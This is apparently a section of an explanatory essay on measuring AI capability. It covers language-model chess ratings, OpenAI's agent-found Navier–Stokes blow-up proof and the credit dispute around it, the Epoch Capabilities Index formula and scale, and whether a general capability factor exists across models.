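| Player | Released | Rating | 95% interval | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium setting | November 2026 | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high setting | September 2026 | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 |
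| Claude Fable 5.2, high setting | November 2026 | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | September 2023 | 1643 | 1545 to 1741 | 118 |
| Random moves | – | 400 | Fixed | 2,003 |
| GPT-5.5, high setting | April 2026 | 378 | 258 to 498 | 38 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 6 | −82 to 95 | 204 |

Gemini 4 Carbon's rating corresponds very roughly to 2130 in over-the-board chess. That would put it ahead of most club players, but against Carlsen at his peak it would score only about one point in 100 games on average. People might do better against these models than the ratings predict, since most of the models' rated opponents were programs, which don't look for an opponent's weaknesses as KataGo's attackers did.

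GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct is more than 1,200 points stronger than GPT-5.5 at chess, though it is far less capable at almost everything else. Its training data may have included more records of chess games, or the list of moves in the prompt may resemble such records closely enough for the model to continue the game well. Either way, a language model's chess rating is poor evidence of its general capability.

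Positions with a single best move test chess judgement more cleanly than full games, in which one illegal move can decide the result. *Chess Puzzles* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has 100 new positions, with the best moves determined by Stockfish. As of December 2025, no leading model had reached 40 per cent. Five people each tried 20 of the puzzles. Two of them, rated 2400 and 2035, solved 75 per cent, and the other three solved between 40 and 50 per cent. Their puzzles were also slightly harder, since AI models score 5.4 percentage points lower on that sample than on the full set.

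None of these tests let the models use chess engines. A model that can run other programs could play exactly as well as Stockfish by giving it each position and copying its move, as could a beginner with a phone. A model that wrote its own engine would deserve more of the credit, as Deep Blue's engineers did. Allowing an engine makes sense if the goal is to get good chess moves, but not if it is to find out what the model has learned about chess.

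### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the pressure, density and velocity of a fluid change over time, and engineers and weather forecasters depend on them. Mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. The mathematician Dallas Albritton, in Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, called it one of the guiding problems of the field.

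On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that blow-up can occur. Metz reported in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. The agents were copies of an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and each worked through many steps on its own. By OpenAI's count, they sent 2.7 million messages on this problem, about 270 per agent or three per agent per hour, and wrote about 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

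OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens for all the problems the agents attempted would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the Navier–Stokes work alone would cost $6.5 million. A game of chess by GPT-6 Astra on the Lichess-based list costs about $1.60, so part of the contrast between chess and mathematics is a difference in spending.

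A single mistake also matters more in chess than in a search for a proof. One blunder can lose a chess game, so every move has to be good enough, whereas thousands of agents can fail to find a proof as long as one succeeds and the others recognise the success. The agents could do this reliably because the programming language Lean can check every step of a suitably written proof. The World team that played Kasparov had no such check when it did not choose the drawing move on move 54.

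### Whose method it was

The agents built on a method called forcing, which two mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, had developed and which Scientific American describes. It uses a term in the equations for an outside force on the fluid. Most experts leave this term out because they assume it doesn't affect whether blow-up occurs, but Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa realised that the force might be enough to cause it.

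Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic began using the method, with help from language models, about a year before OpenAI's announcement. On 15 August they used it to prove blow-up for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, both their work and OpenAI's relied heavily on earlier work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

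OpenAI and Buckmaster disagree about what OpenAI knew. OpenAI says its effort began on 1 September, after it heard a rumour that turned out to concern Buckmaster and Alpöge. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports Buckmaster's claim that OpenAI adopted the method after hearing of the pair's unpublished work. The pair had used OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's, which raised the question of whether their private material had reached OpenAI. The company denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the work before they had finished, and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool could not have influenced the model.

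If OpenAI is right, its agents went from the published literature to the proof in four days, with only a rumour to suggest that the problem could be solved. Even a rumour is useful when deciding whether to spend millions of dollars on an attempt. If Buckmaster is right, the agents started closer to the proof. Under either account, people contributed the central idea.

### Whether the proof exceeds combined human effort

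OpenAI's agents learned from human work, but mathematicians do too, so the fair comparison is what each can achieve with the same published work. Everyone in the field could read the papers on forcing, and nobody had announced a solution before the agents found one.

The union reading of combined human intelligence counts every problem that at least one person can solve. The agents solved a problem outside that total, but that doesn't mean their own total is larger. In the earlier example, Ann, Ben and Cal together could solve eight problems out of ten. A machine that solved only problem 9, which none of them could solve, would have a total of one, compared with their eight. OpenAI's agents used about 170 billion of the 300 billion tokens on other problems, and the September announcement included no second Millennium Prize solution.

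The group that the agents outperformed was also much smaller than humanity, and probably much smaller than the group in Google DeepMind's definition of superintelligence, whose 40,000 experts would put in 400,000 working years. If 500 mathematicians had worked only on this problem since 2000, they would have put in 13,000 working years, about 3 per cent as many. In reality, the field's mathematicians worked on many other things, competed with each other and mostly ignored the forcing term. As with a company, the agents could outperform what the field achieved without outperforming the best it could have done.

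There was also no human team working without AI to compare them with. The closest rivals, Buckmaster and Alpöge, relied on language models too. In November they released a proof, again with heavy use of AI, that blow-up can occur without any outside force. The September proof had not covered that case, so people working with AI were still producing important results on the same equations two months later. It is hard to say how much the people contributed to the November proof, because nobody gave the same models the same problem without human help.

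### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A chess rating and a proof each describe one ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into one number for each model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Its formula is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The symbols have these meanings:

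- The score is the share of the available points that the model should get on a benchmark, between 0 and 1.
- C is the model's capability, the number that the index reports.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals D should score one half.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes D.
- σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

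Without the slope this is Rasch's formula, with an AI model in place of the person and a whole benchmark in place of the question. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the visual-puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should therefore score

σ(0.21 × (150 − 145.4)) = σ(0.966) ≈ 0.72,

or 72 per cent. On WeirdML, a benchmark with the same difficulty but a slope of 0.08, the same model should score only 59 per cent.

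The formula allows comparisons between models that have never been tested on the same benchmark. The 2025 data contained 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. If models X and Y were tested on one benchmark, and Y and Z on another, Y's scores connect X with Z. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores at once.

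The zero of the scale is arbitrary, as it is for Elo ratings, because adding the same amount to every C and D leaves every predicted score unchanged. The unit is arbitrary too, because doubling every C and D and halving every α also leaves the scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by convention, giving a benchmark called WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. In their 2025 figures, GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65 and GPT-4 had one of 1.60, but the ratio of 1.66 between them has no meaning because the zero is arbitrary. Epoch AI now fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

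It is less clear whether equal differences mean equal gains. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the size of the steps comes from the modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ. The formula supports this objection. One could replace every C and D with e^C and e^D and rewrite the formula to use their quotient. The predicted scores would stay the same, but steps that had been equal would grow larger and larger.

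### Where a group of people would stand

The formula does not require the test-taker to be a machine. A team of people could take the benchmarks together and receive an ECI, as long as they met Epoch AI's condition of at least four scores between 10 and 90 per cent. The result would depend heavily on how much time and which tools the team was allowed.

Humanity as a whole is much harder to place. People wrote most benchmark questions and their answers, so for nearly every question at least one person knows the answer. On the union reading, humanity would score close to 100 per cent on almost every benchmark and fail Epoch AI's condition. (Chess Puzzles is an exception, because the answers come from Stockfish.)

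Near 100 per cent, tiny differences in score correspond to large differences in estimated capability. On ARC-AGI, a score of 99 per cent corresponds to an ECI of about 167 and a score of 99.9 per cent to about 178. Benchmark answer keys also contain mistakes, which limit the score even a perfect test-taker can get. Humanity's place on the scale would therefore depend largely on how many of these mistakes there are.

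Ho and colleagues linked their scale to human work by comparing it with time horizons, which measure how long people take to do the tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. The scale predicted time horizons well (R² = 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit). Their formula gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about three hours, and a rise of 0.55 units, roughly a year's progress at the time, makes it 7.6 times longer. But a time horizon describes tasks for one person, so it doesn't predict what a large team could do in the same three hours.

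The highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Extending that trend to 2030 or 2031, the years in Musk's forecast, would not show when AI overtakes all humans combined, because the graph doesn't include a human score.

### A general factor among AI models

A single number is useful only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Ho and colleagues found that they usually do. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their single capability figure for each model explained on average 81 per cent of the variation in scores. Some exceptions followed a pattern. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a software benchmark. On GeoBench, which includes images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better.

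Ho and colleagues describe how Greg Burnham of Epoch AI looked for more than one dimension in essentially the same data. Burnham used principal components analysis, which is related to the factor analysis behind g, and found that two components accounted for most of the variation. The larger component roughly matched the capability figure. Burnham named the other "Claudiness" because it combined strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models.

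The general component is large partly because the analysis mixes old and new models. Vocabulary correlates with shoe size among children aged 5 to 15 because both increase with age, but the correlation nearly disappears among ten-year-olds. Newer language models likewise tend to have more computing power and better training behind them, which improves their results on nearly everything. To learn whether strength in mathematics goes with strength in coding for some other reason, researchers would have to compare models from around the same date. The general component would probably be smaller among those models, and differences such as Claudiness would matter more.

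Uneven profiles also make the overall score depend on which benchmarks are included. Epoch AI gives the example of a model with an ECI of 160 on mathematics benchmarks but only 155 overall. That model would score higher overall if more of the benchmarks were in mathematics. Splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty also changes the result, because the 2025 method then gives the same questions roughly twice the weight. For this reason, Epoch AI publishes separate indices for some fields, which are more useful than the overall score to a company choosing a model for programming.

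A specialist chess engine has an extremely uneven profile of abilities. Suppose four language models take tests in mathematics, coding and chess, and each model gets the same score on all three.

| System | Mathematics | Coding | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Model B | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Model C | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Model D | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Chess engine | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Among the four language models, every correlation is 1, and a single factor explains all the variation in scores. Adding the chess engine leaves the correlation between mathematics and coding at 1 but lowers the correlation between mathematics and chess to 0. Chess is then unrelated to the general factor, although none of the language models has changed. With 100 language models of the same four kinds and one engine, the correlation between mathematics and chess would still be 0.91, so the result depends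 on the proportion of specialists in the sample.

In practice the sample includes none of them. Stockfish can't read a mathematics question, so it could never get the four middling scores that Epoch AI requires. On Chess Puzzles it would score 100 per cent, because its own choices are the answer key. Burnham's factor therefore describes systems that could all attempt a wide range of tests and, like g, it doesn't apply to anything outside that group.
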